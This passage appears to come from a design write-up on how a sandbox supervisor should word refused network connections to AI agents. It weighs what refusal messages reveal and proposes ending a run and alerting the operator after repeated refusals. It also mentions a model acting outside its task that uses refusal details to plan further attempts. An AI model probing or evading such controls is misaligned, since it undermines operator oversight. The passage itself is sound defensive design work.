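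Confirming that policy blocked one host reveals little, because hostile code can already test a host by trying to connect to it. This weakens the argument for a generic failure, which is that an explanation helps an attacker learn the rules. Showing the full allowlist would reveal more, because it may name internal services that the code would not have guessed. The supervisor should therefore report that policy forbids the refused destination, and keep the rule number, the rest of the list and the proxy's address in the operator's entry.

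A model acting outside its task could still use the explanation to plan its next attempt. A vague message would not reliably prevent this and would confuse models doing legitimate work. The supervisor can instead end the run after a set number of refusals and alert the operator.

The supervisor should also state the kind of failure explicitly. Woo and colleagues' software had to infer it from the wording of the error, and on one benchmark it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of explicit errors. A client given the exact kind of each fault scored 17 to 19 points higher on that benchmark. The supervisor can report that it refused the connection, and it may be able to name a permitted alternative. When Xu and Wu replaced a message that only reported missing permission with one that named the login tool, completion rose from 0% to 53%. For the font, the supervisor could tell the model to use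 an installed one.
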